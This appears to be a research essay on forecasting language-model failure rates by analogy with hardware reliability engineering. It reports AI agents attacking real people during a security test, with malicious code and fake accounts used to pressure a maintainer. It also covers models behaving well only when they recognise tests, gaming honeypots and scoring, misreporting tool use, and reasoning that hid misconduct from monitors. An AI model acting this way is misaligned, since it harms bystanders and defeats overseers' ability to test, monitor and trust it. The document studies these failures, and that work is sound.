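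Material samples do not pose this problem. A solder joint cracks because of strain, whether the heat comes from a test chamber or a summer afternoon. If a joint lasts longer in the laboratory than in service, some physical condition must differ, and engineers can look for it and measure it. The nearest physical equivalent is the masked failure of the battery strap, which engineers exposed by running batteries at room temperature. Testers of a language model cannot be sure they can reproduce normal conditions in the same way, because the model responds to the content of its input, and any invented situation may contain signs that it is a test.

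Making a scenario harsher can strengthen those signs. Claude Mythos Preview showed clear awareness mainly in particular settings, including the most extreme scenarios. Suppose a model misbehaves in one ordinary conversation in 100,000. A tempting scenario makes misbehavior 100 times as likely, but the model recognizes 80 percent of these tests and then behaves well, so testers see misbehavior in one session in 5,000. A more extreme scenario makes misbehavior 1,000 times as likely, but the model recognizes 99 percent of the tests, so testers see misbehavior in one session in 10,000. The harsher test produces failures half as often, and an engineer extrapolating from these two results would wrongly conclude that temptation makes the model safer.

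### Fixing weaknesses without a failure rate

Finding weaknesses can be worthwhile even when nobody can calculate how often they will matter. Hobbs's case for cheap fixes also applies to agents. A developer can make an agent check whether each reply is complete and ask again if it is not. This protects users whether replies are cut off in one task in 20 or one in 2,000.

Pan and colleagues take a similar view. They recommend verifying information before an agent relies on it, controlling what it stores in memory and limiting what it can do without permission. They regard these as sound engineering practices but say that nobody has yet quantified their effect on reliability in the field. They also want a separate system, which the agent cannot disable, to check its actions. If that system blocks a prohibited action, it does so whether or not the model treats the situation as a test.

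Fixes to the model's own behavior are harder to trust because they may work only under conditions like those of the test. In the classifier experiment, the researchers retrained the network on the same attacks they used to test it, with pictures from the same set of 10,000. Its accuracy recovered, which shows that it learned to handle those attacks, though part of the recovery may have come from having already seen the pictures. The result does not show that the classifier would resist a different attack.

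Fable 5.2 may be an example of the same problem. In peralice's wider set of honeypots, it cheated about 10 percent of the time on average, compared with about 30 percent for Opus 5.5. But it exploited flaws in the scoring of an ordinary programming task, for instance by doing an unusual amount of work outside the part of the program that the test measured. Peralice tentatively concluded that the two models exploit weak scoring about equally often, and that Fable 5.2 is mainly better at avoiding recognizable traps. Training on honeypots is only one possible explanation for the difference. Whatever the cause, a company that chose a model by its honeypot score would have overestimated the improvement, as buyers of lead-acid batteries did when manufacturers designed mainly for the hot test.

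Developers can reduce this risk by keeping some scenarios out of training and using them only to check whether a fix works. If the misbehavior disappears from the training scenarios but continues in the others, the fix was too narrow. But if the reserved scenarios also look like tests, a model that has only learned to behave well in tests will pass them, so developers also need to check records of real use for the same misbehavior.

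## What is known about failure mechanisms in language models

Engineers need to know which mechanism the stress speeds up before they can convert a harsh test into a forecast. Researchers have long lists of the ways language models fail, but they can explain few of them. For example, Pan and colleagues classify the "failure mechanisms" of AI systems. But most of their entries, such as incorrect predictions, wrong tool choices and skipped checks, are what a reliability engineer would call failure modes, which describe how a system fails rather than what makes it fail.

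A proposed failure mechanism in a language model should meet the same standard as one in a chip or a leaking program. It should identify what builds up over time or what triggers the failure, and it should predict how the failure varies with a stressor. Researchers should be able to check it by looking inside the model, or by changing the supposed cause and seeing whether the failure changes too. The leak in the online bookstore meets this standard because lost memory builds up, engineers can change the leak rate, and the time to failure is inversely proportional to that rate. Electromigration in a chip also meets it, because an engineer can see the gap in the metal track under a microscope, and Black's equation gives the time the gap takes to form as a function of current and temperature.

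### Errors that accumulate over many steps

An AI agent may take dozens of steps to complete a task, and one mistake can spoil everything after it. If each step succeeds with probability r, independently of the others, a task of H steps succeeds with probability

P = r^H

An agent that gets 98 percent of its steps right would complete about 85 percent of 8-step tasks but only 13 percent of 100-step tasks.

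*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) tested this formula on nine models, almost all from 2024. In three of the four tasks, the model followed a series of instructions to update account balances, track a variable or edit a piece of text. In the fourth, it used a tool to follow a chain of links, each of which revealed only the next. The formula described the results better than a straight line or a sudden threshold in 28 of the 36 combinations of model and task. In the other eight, the success rate held up until the task reached a certain length and then collapsed.

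A collapse of this kind makes extrapolation dangerous. Under the formula, the success rate at 16 steps should be the square of the rate at 8 steps. The table compares this prediction with four models' results on the hidden chain.

| Model | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps | 16 steps, predicted from 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 87% | 13% | 76% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 93% | 67% | 0% | 45% |
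| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 67% | 27% | 45% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 20% | 7% | 4% |

The percentages look like counts out of 15, so each is uncertain, but chance is unlikely to explain the result for Qwen2.5-72B. A tester who stopped at 8 steps would have overestimated that model's success rate at 16 steps by a factor of about six.

Longer tasks also give the model more text to read, and models can lose track of information in long texts. Mittal tried to separate the effect of text length from that of the number of steps by presenting the same instructions in three ways. In the normal version, the model received one instruction per turn and could see the whole history. In the compressed version, it saw only recent turns and a summary of the current state. In the single-message version, it received all the instructions at once. Each doubling of the number of steps cut the odds of success by about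 36 percent in the normal version, 50 percent in the compressed version and 33 percent in the single-message version. Mittal concluded that the number of steps causes the decline and the length of the text does not.

The experiment does not fully support this conclusion. The compressed version removed information as well as text, so the model may have done worse because it could no longer see its earlier work. In the other two versions, the text still grew with the number of steps. The results show that cutting the history is a poor remedy, but not whether length itself does harm. A cleaner test would add irrelevant text while keeping the number of steps fixed.

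Even if the number of steps is what matters, Mittal's formula does not explain why a step fails. The same arithmetic applies to a circuit board that stops working when any one of its 1,000 solder joints breaks. The board's chance of survival is the product of the joints' chances, but an engineer still has to find out what cracks a joint. The formula is therefore a pattern fitted to data that describes how errors combine, and r summarizes whatever causes them.

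The data also give reason to doubt that r is constant. On average, 58 percent of steps were correct in the first third of a long run and 44 percent in the last third. Mittal takes this as a sign that the risk of error rises during a run. But one wrong account balance can make every later balance wrong, so accuracy would fall even if new errors arrived at a steady rate. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would have to measure how often runs that are still correct make their first error at each step.

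Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, found that the decline depends heavily on the kind of work. They gave ten open models tasks that would take a person from a few minutes to more than two hours, and gave partial credit for unfinished work. From the shortest tasks to the longest, the average score fell from 0.90 to 0.44 in software engineering, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing. These results don't directly contradict Mittal's because, as Khanal and colleagues point out, human working time is an imperfect guide to the number of steps an agent takes. But the results make it unlikely that a rate of decay measured on one kind of task applies to another.

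### Where the errors enter

A failure analysis would start from the failed run and work backward. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) did this in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* for 95 failed runs, mostly from two systems in which several agents work together on questions. They had Anthropic's Claude read each run in full and record the earliest fault that led to the failure. Where they could measure the fault's position, it typically occurred 18 percent of the way through the run.

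This is earlier than the formula implies. If errors arrived at a constant rate, any error were fatal, and half of all runs succeeded, the median fatal error in failed runs would come about 42 percent of the way through. With the same assumptions about errors, a median of 18 percent would require about 98 percent of runs to fail. Part of the difference may be an artifact, because agents that have gone wrong often repeat themselves, which lengthens the run and makes the error look earlier. The early steps may also be riskier, because agents make their plans then.

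In 42 percent of runs, an agent made a wrong decision although it had the information it needed. In 26 percent, it invented something, such as a fact or the result of a search it had never run, and in 11 percent it misread or ignored something it had observed. The other faults included garbled handoffs between agents, broken tools and defective instructions.

In 44 runs, an agent checked a wrong result and approved it. The original fault was a wrong decision in 16 runs, invented information in 16, a garbled handoff in 6, a misread observation in 4 and a defective instruction in 2. Any of these faults could produce the same symptom, so, as with short circuits, knowing the failure mode is not enough to identify the mechanism.

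Some of the failures came from outside the agents. In 26 of 58 runs of one system, a content filter at the model's provider blocked a request and stopped the run. In 25 of these, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. In 21 of those 25, the published labels attributed the failure to an agent other than the one whose request was blocked. These failures reveal nothing about how the model reasons, just as the test cable's failure during the HALT of the hi-fi equipment revealed nothing about the equipment.

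Wang and colleagues come closer to a mechanism when they describe why errors persist. In 74 of the 95 runs, the agents stored a wrong belief or plan and used it again. In 68, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, but in 60 of those no agent acted on it. In 19 of the 60, an agent acknowledged the evidence but carried on. Agents that noticed a problem usually changed their next action but kept the underlying belief, so the problem returned.

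A stored false belief builds up and spreads. Researchers could test its role by correcting it partway through a run and letting the agents continue, but Wang and colleagues did not rerun any agents. They judged from the records that restoring an agent's earlier state would have been enough to avoid the failure in 35 runs, while in 56 the fault lay in a plan, instruction or stopping rule that would have produced the failure again. Because they studied only failures, they cannot say how often agents hold the same kind of false belief, notice it and still succeed. No human has checked a sample of Claude's records, although the starting points it recorded were within one step of earlier human labels in 59 percent of the runs that had them.

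Unlike Wang and colleagues, an engineer examining a failed chip can see the damage and compare the chip with an identical one that still works.

### Changes in a model's character

Developers train language models to respond as a helpful assistant, but further training can change that character in unexpected ways. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the assistant wrote code with security flaws and did not mention them. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 percent of the time on selected questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, so the flawed code could not have been the whole cause. The intentions it implied on the assistant's part seem to have mattered too.

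Other researchers looked for the cause inside the models. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and a trait often corresponds to a direction among them. The further the activations lie in that direction, the more the output shows the trait. Researchers can strengthen the trait by adding the direction to the activations, or weaken it by subtracting the direction, without changing the prompt.

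A team at OpenAI found a direction in GPT-4o's activations that was most active on text from morally dubious characters. Pushing the activations along this direction made a normal model misbehave, and pushing them the opposite way made a misbehaving model behave better. Anna Soligo and colleagues extracted a similar direction from one small misbehaving model. Removing it from others that had learned to misbehave from different data also greatly reduced their misbehavior.

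Soligo's result is the stronger evidence because the misbehavior faded when a direction was removed, which shows that the misbehavior depended on that direction. Battery engineers had similar evidence when they wrapped the negative strap in separator material and it stopped breaking. Pushing activations far beyond their usual range, by contrast, is a kind of overstress, and it could produce misbehavior through a mechanism that would never operate in the unmodified model.

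Some evidence also shows how the effect varies with its cause. Runjin Chen and colleagues identified activation directions for malice, flattery and making up facts in two small open models. They trained the models on various kinds of flawed data and measured how far the training moved the activations along each direction. The shift correlated closely (0.76 to 0.97) with how strongly the trait appeared afterwards. This resembles a curve of damage against stress, except that the researchers measured the stress inside the model. A developer would also want to know how far a given set of training data will move the activations, and what that implies for ordinary conversations.

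A model's character can also shift during a conversation, without training. In January 2026 Christina Lu and colleagues described a direction in a model's activations that measures how far the model is acting as its usual assistant. They called it the Assistant Axis. Conversations about programming kept the models they studied close to their usual position on the axis. Conversations with emotionally vulnerable users, or about the model's own nature, moved them away from it, and harmful or bizarre answers became more likely. Keeping the activations within their normal range along the axis made harmful answers less common.

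The results suggest that persona drift is more a response to a trigger than the gradual change its name implies. The user's latest message predicted the model's position on the axis fairly well, but was much worse at predicting how far the model had moved since its previous reply. If the content of the latest message matters most, merely making conversations longer would not accelerate the drift, so testers would have to change what the conversations are about.

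Of the failures considered here, these changes of character come closest to having a known mechanism. Researchers can identify something inside the model, alter it and watch the behavior change. This is like finding the gap in a chip's metal track and showing that repairing it restores the current. Researchers don't yet have an equivalent of Black's equation that relates the amount of each stress to the amount of damage. They also only partly understand why training on bad code changes a model's character in this way.

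### A replay of the July incident

Harmful choices by a capable agent are harder to study, partly because they are rare and depend on the situation. An accident in July 2026 gave researchers some cases to work with. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing agents on a security exercise to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had given the agents access to the open internet and disabled some safety filters. According to its *Incident Report*, agents took unauthorized action against real people and organizations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine such runs among the 43 by its model Claude Mythos 5, which leaves one among the 79 by other models.

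In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. No real-world harm resulted, according to AISI (2026).

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident in a simulator without internet access. This part of failure analysis is easier for software than for hardware. A chip fails once and is destroyed when cut open, whereas the institute could return the model to the same point in the attack as often as it liked, change one thing and run it again.

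The researchers started with a summary the agent had written of its own work when it ran out of room for the full history. The summary called real people "personas", so they first replaced such wording with neutral language. They then added between 0 and 16 statements clarifying the situation, in particular that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They ran each model 25 times at each of nine levels, and counted an attack if the model harmed the maintainer, tried to, or prepared to.

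The clarifications did not lower Mythos 5's attack rate, which counts against the obvious explanation that the model had misunderstood who its target was. An explicit instruction not to attack the maintainer did lower the rate, but the model still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate with that instruction could be anywhere from about 3 to 31 percent.

The researchers also stopped the model and asked it about its situation. Mythos 5 often continued the attack in situations where it said, when asked, that doing so would harm a real person. Most other models showed the same inconsistency to some degree, though for some it nearly vanished when the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real.

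When Mythos 5 answered that the maintainer was simulated, it gave poor reasons. The researchers collected 15 kinds of invalid argument across the models. The most common was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding tool, which many human programmers also have. Another was that the date was 2026, which is not evidence of a simulation, since the model itself came out in June of that year. Every invalid argument favored the conclusion that let the attack continue. In runs with all 16 clarifications, Mythos 5 also became more likely to call the maintainer simulated as the task went on, without new evidence.

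Järviniemi and colleagues call this a form of "motivated reasoning". They suggest that training may have rewarded models for reaching whatever conclusions let them finish the task. Their explanation includes both a cause and a trigger for the failure. It fits the finding that clarifications didn't help, since a model that reasons toward a convenient conclusion can explain away each one. But they acknowledge that their evidence is indirect, because they lacked information about how Anthropic trained the model. A direct test, which only a developer could easily run, would be to train two copies of a model, penalize one for finishing tasks on false premises, and compare their attack rates in the replay.

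The evidence is also limited because the researchers relied heavily on the model's written reasoning and its answers to questions, which they had just shown could be misleading. Failure analysis of a chip does not have this weakness, because a physical defect such as a gap in a metal track does not depend on anyone's account of it.

### The same result for different reasons

To find out whether the incident was a fluke, the institute also tested eight models on 100 invented scenarios. Each scenario was a security exercise in which the agent had already failed several times and could attack an outsider to get further. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code, and the main reason stated in its reasoning when it did not try.

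| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Outside the task, or harmful |
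| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 have the same score, but an engineer should not treat them alike. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because of practical obstacles it had met or expected, so it might have attacked in an easier setting or with more skill, which resembles a masked failure. The stated reasons are only indicative, because many runs mixed several of them, but they suggest that skill is one of the stressors. Attack rates also rose from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5, and from GPT-5.5 to its more capable successors.

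Anthropic's later models attacked much less, but they also recognized the scenarios as tests far more often, so Järviniemi and colleagues do not conclude that the company found and removed the cause. GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, may have attacked more readily than it would on the real internet, because 89 percent of its runs included a statement that the results of its actions were fabricated.

Similar incidents elsewhere had partly different causes. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems. In all four, the models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Mythos 5, by contrast, kept attacking in the replay after the researchers had corrected the facts. The incidents may also share a cause, because Järviniemi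 and colleagues report that Anthropic, too, found reasoning biased toward the view that targets were simulated.

Language model failures are also harder to collect than returned chips. Anthropic found three of the four cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts, but that search missed a set of transcripts containing the fourth. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, of which Claude reviewed 9.2 million, and found no other case as serious. A misleading justification can hide a failure from such a search. According to Järviniemi and colleagues, Anthropic's monitoring system would probably not have flagged one of the incidents, because the model's reasoning made its actions look legitimate.

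### Whether interpretability can supply mechanisms

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model, and its advocates expect it to identify failure mechanisms as failure analysis does for chips. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in 2025 that the company aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. The work on character supports this hope. Within about a year of the discovery that narrow training could cause broad misbehavior, several teams had found directions in models' internal activations that controlled it, and a direction found in one trained model also worked in others. Researchers can also read and change any number inside a model, which no engineer can do with the atoms in a chip.

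Some researchers doubt that most failures have such compact causes. Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued in 2025 that language models, like the weather or the brain, are complex systems whose behavior may not reduce to a few mechanisms that people can understand. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, argued the same year that interpretability methods are useful as one safeguard among several but unlikely to show reliably that a model is safe, partly because researchers cannot tell how much they have missed.

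The July incident fits the skeptical view better than the work on character does. The attack followed from a combination of circumstances, including a hard task, repeated failure, internet access, enough skill to attempt the attack and no explicit ban on it. Removing any one of these might have prevented the attack, so it may have no single cause. Pan and colleagues say a severe incident of this kind can involve failures at four levels, from the technical components to the oversight of the test.

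Failures can be predictable even when they have many causes. Chips fail in many ways, and engineers use a separate formula for each mechanism. They can do this because the list of mechanisms is fairly short and changes little for years, although switching the wiring from aluminum to copper changed the constants for electromigration. Developers replace language models every few months, and researchers have to locate the direction that represents a trait again in each new model. They can do that quickly if the new model represents the trait in a similar way, but they have to start again if it fails for a new reason.

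Researchers with access to the model could combine the two lines of research in the replay. They could look for the internal state that corresponds to treating the maintainer as simulated, weaken it by degrees and rerun the attack at each level. If the attack rate fell steadily, they would have a cause they could adjust and measure. If it stayed the same, the model's talk of simulation would look more like an excuse than a cause, and they would have to look for another cause.

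## Forecasting AI failure rates without a known mechanism

Developers can estimate how often a language model fails without knowing why. The simplest way is to run it in conversations typical of ordinary use and count the failures. Suppose testers run 100,000 such conversations and see no harmful action. If each conversation has a probability p of containing one, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)^100,000, which falls to 5 percent when p is about 3 in 100,000. The testers can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the rate is at most about 3 in 100,000.

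A failure rate at that limit would still produce 30,000 harmful actions in a billion conversations. To lower the limit to one in a billion, testers would need about 3 billion conversations without a failure. Butler and Finelli described the same difficulty for aircraft software.

This calculation needs no theory of failure, but it depends on how testers collect and check the conversations. If they notice only half of the harmful actions, the limit doubles to 6 in 100,000. The conversations must also be independent. Suppose the testers wrote 1,000 prompts and ran each 100 times. If failure depends mainly on the prompt, they have in effect tested only 1,000 cases, and the limit rises to 3 in 1,000.

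Repeated runs of one task can be far from independent. Khanal and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-4o completed 61 percent of retail tasks in a single attempt. If every attempt at every task had an independent 61 percent chance of success, the model would succeed eight times in a row on about 2 percent of tasks. It did so on 25 percent, presumably because it nearly always solved some tasks and rarely solved others.

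### Short conversations and long ones

Testers can collect 100,000 conversations quickly by running many short ones at once. But short conversations can be used to predict failures in long ones only if the risk at each step does not depend on what came before. In a program that leaks memory, the risk depends on how much has already leaked. If 2,100 copies of the online bookstore each ran for an hour, they would together run for about 88 days, the predicted life of one copy. None would fail, because each copy starts with its memory free.

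A slow rise in risk is easy to miss. Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a harmful action at the first turn of a conversation, and the chance grows by 5 percent with each further turn. In 10,000 conversations of eight turns, testers would see nine or ten failures. If they assumed a constant risk, they would predict failures in about 1.2 percent of 100-turn conversations, but the true figure would be about 23 percent. They could hardly detect the rise from so few failures, since the risk at the eighth turn is only 1.4 times the risk at the first.

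There is evidence that an AI agent's chance of failing depends on what has already happened in the run. Khanal and colleagues point out that errors tend to cluster, because a confused agent usually stays confused. Some models moved several places in the ranking between tasks that take a person 5 to 30 minutes and tasks that take more than two hours. The strongest models were also the most prone to what Khanal and colleagues call meltdown, which occurred in up to 19 percent of runs. In a meltdown, an agent stops working coherently and, for example, repeats the same tool calls. They attribute this to the more ambitious plans that strong models attempt. A test on short tasks would give these models little chance to try such plans.

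### Fitting lifetimes to conversations

Statisticians can study the effect of history directly by treating a conversation as a test unit with a lifetime. Li, Krishnan and Padman did this in *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025) with nine models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 700 questions from 39 academic subjects. They kept the conversations in which the model's first answer was correct, then sent up to eight messages pressing it to change that answer, for instance by claiming expertise or making emotional appeals. The lifetime was the number of messages before the first wrong answer. Conversations that survived all eight were censored, like units still working at the end of a life test. The data covered 36,951 turns.

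They compared several statistical models, including one that has the same form as an accelerated life test:

ln T = μ + σε

T is the lifetime and ε is random variation with a fixed distribution, such as the one that gives a Weibull curve. μ depends on the subject, the difficulty of the question, the language model answering, and how much each message differs in meaning from what came before. Changing μ multiplies every lifetime by the same factor, as an acceleration factor does.

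The Weibull version did best overall. Given two conversations, it correctly predicted which would fail first about 87 percent of the time. Abrupt changes between messages had the largest effect. For GPT-4o, they cut the expected lifetime to about 15 percent of its usual value, an acceleration factor of nearly 7.

Some of the other results are less certain. The Weibull model's predicted probabilities had about half the error of a standard alternative that multiplies the risk of failure instead of rescaling time. But a closely related model had an error of 0.000 at the eighth message, although 52 of the 140 test conversations had not failed by then. It is implausible that the model predicted almost perfectly which conversations would survive, so the eight-message limit probably distorted the comparison.

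Li and colleagues also concluded that gradual change protects a conversation, because conversations with more accumulated change lasted longer. If they added up the change only until the first wrong answer, this correlation could be an artifact, since longer conversations have more time to accumulate change.

On the test set, the model raised an alert before the wrong answer in 76 percent of the conversations that failed, typically two turns ahead. It also raised an alert in 19 percent of the conversations that did not fail.

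However, the experiment did not test whether the formula can predict failures under other conditions. The test conversations came from the same benchmark as the fitting data, with the same nine models, kinds of pressure and eight-message limit. The formula also has a separate term for each model, so it cannot make predictions for a model that was not in the fitting data.

### Extrapolating to rarer failures

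Another approach extrapolates from a small number of queries to a large one. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, build on the fact that a model's answers to the same query vary. A query that the model refuses nearly every time may get a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts. They call this chance the query's elicitation probability, p. Testers can use p to measure how close a query came to causing a failure, even if none occurred.

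The method begins by measuring p for each query in the evaluation. Testers can sample many answers and count the harmful ones. If they are interested in one specific harmful text, they can instead calculate the probability that the model would produce it, which is much cheaper and works even when p is tiny. They then convert each p to a score:

s = −ln(−ln p)

The score rises with p and can take any value, so an extrapolated score always converts back to a probability between 0 and 1. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, says that for many distributions the share of queries scoring above s eventually falls exponentially as s rises. A plot of the logarithm of that share is then a straight line:

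ln(share of queries scoring above s) = as + b

Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores. To forecast the most dangerous query among n, they extend the line until the share is 1/n, read off the score and convert it back to a probability.

Suppose that in an evaluation of 1,000 queries the line puts the top 1 percent at one in a million and the top 0.1 percent at one in 10,000. On this scale, each tenfold increase in the number of queries then multiplies −ln p by two-thirds:

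| Number of queries | Highest elicitation probability expected |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 |

The testers might have seen no harmful answers in the evaluation but would still have reason to expect some after release, even if no single query was likely to produce one. If each of 100,000 queries had a 1 in 100,000 chance of a harmful answer, the chance of at least one would be 63 percent.

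To check the method, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000 queries and compared them with the results from samples of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast for the most dangerous query was within a factor of 10 of the actual value 72 percent of the time. It was too low 34 percent of the time, which would make a model look safer than it is.

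The average error was 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 50. An alternative that fitted a normal distribution to all the scores did worse, with an average error of a factor of about 250, and its forecasts were too low 72 percent of the time. The two methods differed much more when Jones and colleagues forecast how often queries would exceed a set danger level, with errors of a factor of about 6 to 7 for their method and at least 2,000 for the alternative. As with the springs and the gate oxides, the choice of formula matters most when forecasting far from the data.

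The largest extrapolation they tested was nearly a thousandfold. They suggest extending the line to billions of queries, which is four or more powers of ten beyond anything they checked.

The method also assumes that evaluation queries and post-release queries come from the same distribution. This was true by construction in the experiments because both samples came from the same set of generated queries. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when the distribution changes, and they acknowledge that attackers may adapt their queries to the model.

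Even with an unchanged distribution, the line can bend if some failures have a different cause. Suppose one query in 50,000 is in a language in which the model's refusals do not work. An evaluation of 1,000 queries has only a 2 percent chance of including such a query. Without one, the ten highest scores all come from other kinds of query, so a line fitted to them does not reflect this weakness. Among a million queries after release, about 20 would be in that language. This resembles a masked failure, except that the small sample, rather than a faster mechanism, hides the weakness.

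### Forecasts from past traffic

Developers who already have a model in service can test a new one on real queries instead of inventing them. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user message, and had the new model write the next reply. Automated graders then counted 20 kinds of misbehavior, such as sexual content or deceiving the user about tool use. After release, the researchers ran the same graders on the new model's real conversations to check the forecasts. They analyzed about 1.3 million conversations in all.

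The simulation's conditions are no harsher than normal use, so it is not an accelerated test. The researchers need no acceleration factor and use the failure rate in the simulation as the forecast.

The forecasts for GPT-5.4 were fixed before the real rates were examined, although the method had been updated after the model's release. Forecasts for two earlier releases were made after the fact. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. Where the rate of a misbehavior changed at least 1.5-fold between models, the simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 comparable cases. OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts that previously caused misbehavior, predicted the direction correctly in 7 of the 13. This supports the earlier point that a harsh test may rank models wrongly for ordinary use.

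The simulation had less of an advantage over a simpler forecast, which assumed that rates would not change from the previous model. For GPT-5.4, the simulation came closer to the actual rate in only 11 of 20 categories and was not better on average. Many rates had barely changed, but among the 11 categories whose rates had changed at least 1.5-fold, the simulation came closer in 8. It is therefore most useful when rates have changed, which is also when developers most need a forecast.

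The worst prediction was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched the web. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They then ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own release, which should have made the simulated rates match the real ones, but the categories with the largest errors still didn't match. The errors therefore came mainly from how the simulation reproduced the product, including its tools, and much less from the use of older conversations. With a perfect simulation, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

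Using real conversations also greatly reduces test awareness. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 whether a record came from a test or from real use, it classified 5.1 percent of the simulated conversations as tests, compared with 5.4 percent of real ones and 99 to 100 percent of those from conventional evaluations.

The simulation can also miss errors that the new model would build up over several turns, because the new model writes only one reply and the earlier replies came from the old model. In preliminary experiments, the researchers saw no clear benefit from simulating more turns, but they tested chat, not long agent tasks. Agents are harder to simulate because their tools act on files and websites that have since changed. In a separate experiment with coding agents, a second model imitated the tools' responses. When it had access to the original code and records of past tool calls,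 another model could not tell the simulated work from real work.

Even a simulation of 1 million conversations has only about a 10 percent chance of including a failure that occurs once in 10 million. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting for this afterward. If such conversations make up 1 percent of traffic and half of the test, each failure among them counts as one-fiftieth of a failure. This would accelerate testing by a known factor, because the developer can measure how common risky conversations are. But it helps only with kinds of risk the developer has thought to look for and that occur in past traffic.

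### Whether experience carries over

Engineers trust some acceleration models that lack a full theory, such as the inverse power law, because they have long experience with them. Developers could come to trust forecasts from past traffic in the same way, since each release lets them compare predicted rates with real ones. OpenAI has 60 such comparisons from three releases, though it made only a third of the predictions without knowing the outcome. The extreme-value method and the survival models have no such record yet, because researchers have checked them only against more data of the same kind.

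Past failures are a good guide to future ones only while the units stay similar. Peck's humidity constants needed revising after five years, partly because the materials had changed. Language models change faster. The conversations in OpenAI's study came from four models released within about seven months, and calculator hacking was new in one of them, GPT-5.1. A forecast limited to known kinds of misbehavior could not have included it. Williams and colleagues say that an automated search of the simulated replies would have found it before release, but they established this only after the release.

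Pan and colleagues propose that a reliability claim must rest on results for the exact configuration in service. A developer who changes a prompt, policy, model, tool, skill or workflow should document the change and retest every part it affects, because the earlier evidence may no longer apply. They would also require a new version number and an independent test for each change that a self-modifying agent keeps.

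If a developer tests ten versions of a model in 10,000 conversations each and sees no failures, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is 3 in 100,000 only if all ten versions have the same failure rate. Without that assumption, only the latest version's own 10,000 conversations count towards its limit, which is 3 in 10,000. An agent with a lasting memory can also change its behavior without an update, because what it stores can affect what it does later. Its developer would have to test it with the kinds of memory it is likely to accumulate, or restrict what it can store.

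Still, there is evidence that the rule is not excessive. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehavior often varied more over a single model's deployment than between models. Some of this variation may have come from changes to the model's standing instructions, which are among the changes that Pan and colleagues say should prompt a retest.

### Counting failures without counting use

Field records could eventually replace forecasts, but calculating a failure rate requires dividing the number of failures by the amount of use, which Pan and colleagues call exposure. They show why exposure matters using California reports on self-driving cars, whose test drivers had to record each time a car left autonomous mode.

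| Company | Exits from autonomous mode, Dec. 2017 to Nov. 2019 | Exits per 1,000 miles |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 |

Waymo had the most exits but the lowest rate, because its cars drove much farther. Its rate seemed to be falling by about 2 percent a month. But its monthly counts varied about twice as much as they would if exits happened independently at a steady rate. Once Pan and colleagues allowed for this, they could not distinguish the decline from chance. Clustered failures also weaken the zero-failure calculation, because they make a given number of trials less informative.

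Public reports of AI incidents usually describe what went wrong but not how much the system was used. Pan and colleagues conclude that such reports can help engineers classify causes but can't be used to estimate failure rates. For an agent, use could be measured in hours of work or tool calls, and each record would also need the versions of the model and tools, the contents of memory and the permissions in force. Pan and colleagues know of no public collection of field data like this. Developers have some of the information in their logs, so outsiders depend on them to publish it.

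### METR's review of a low-risk judgment

Developers have to decide whether to release a model even when they cannot calculate its failure rate. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic argued that catastrophic harm from misaligned models was unlikely, partly because experience with earlier models made severe, widespread and undetected misalignment unlikely in the current ones. This is reasoning from similar units, and it is less reliable if models' abilities and tendencies change suddenly as they grow, a possibility Anthropic listed among the report's limitations. Anthropic also acknowledged that test awareness might be more common than it believed.

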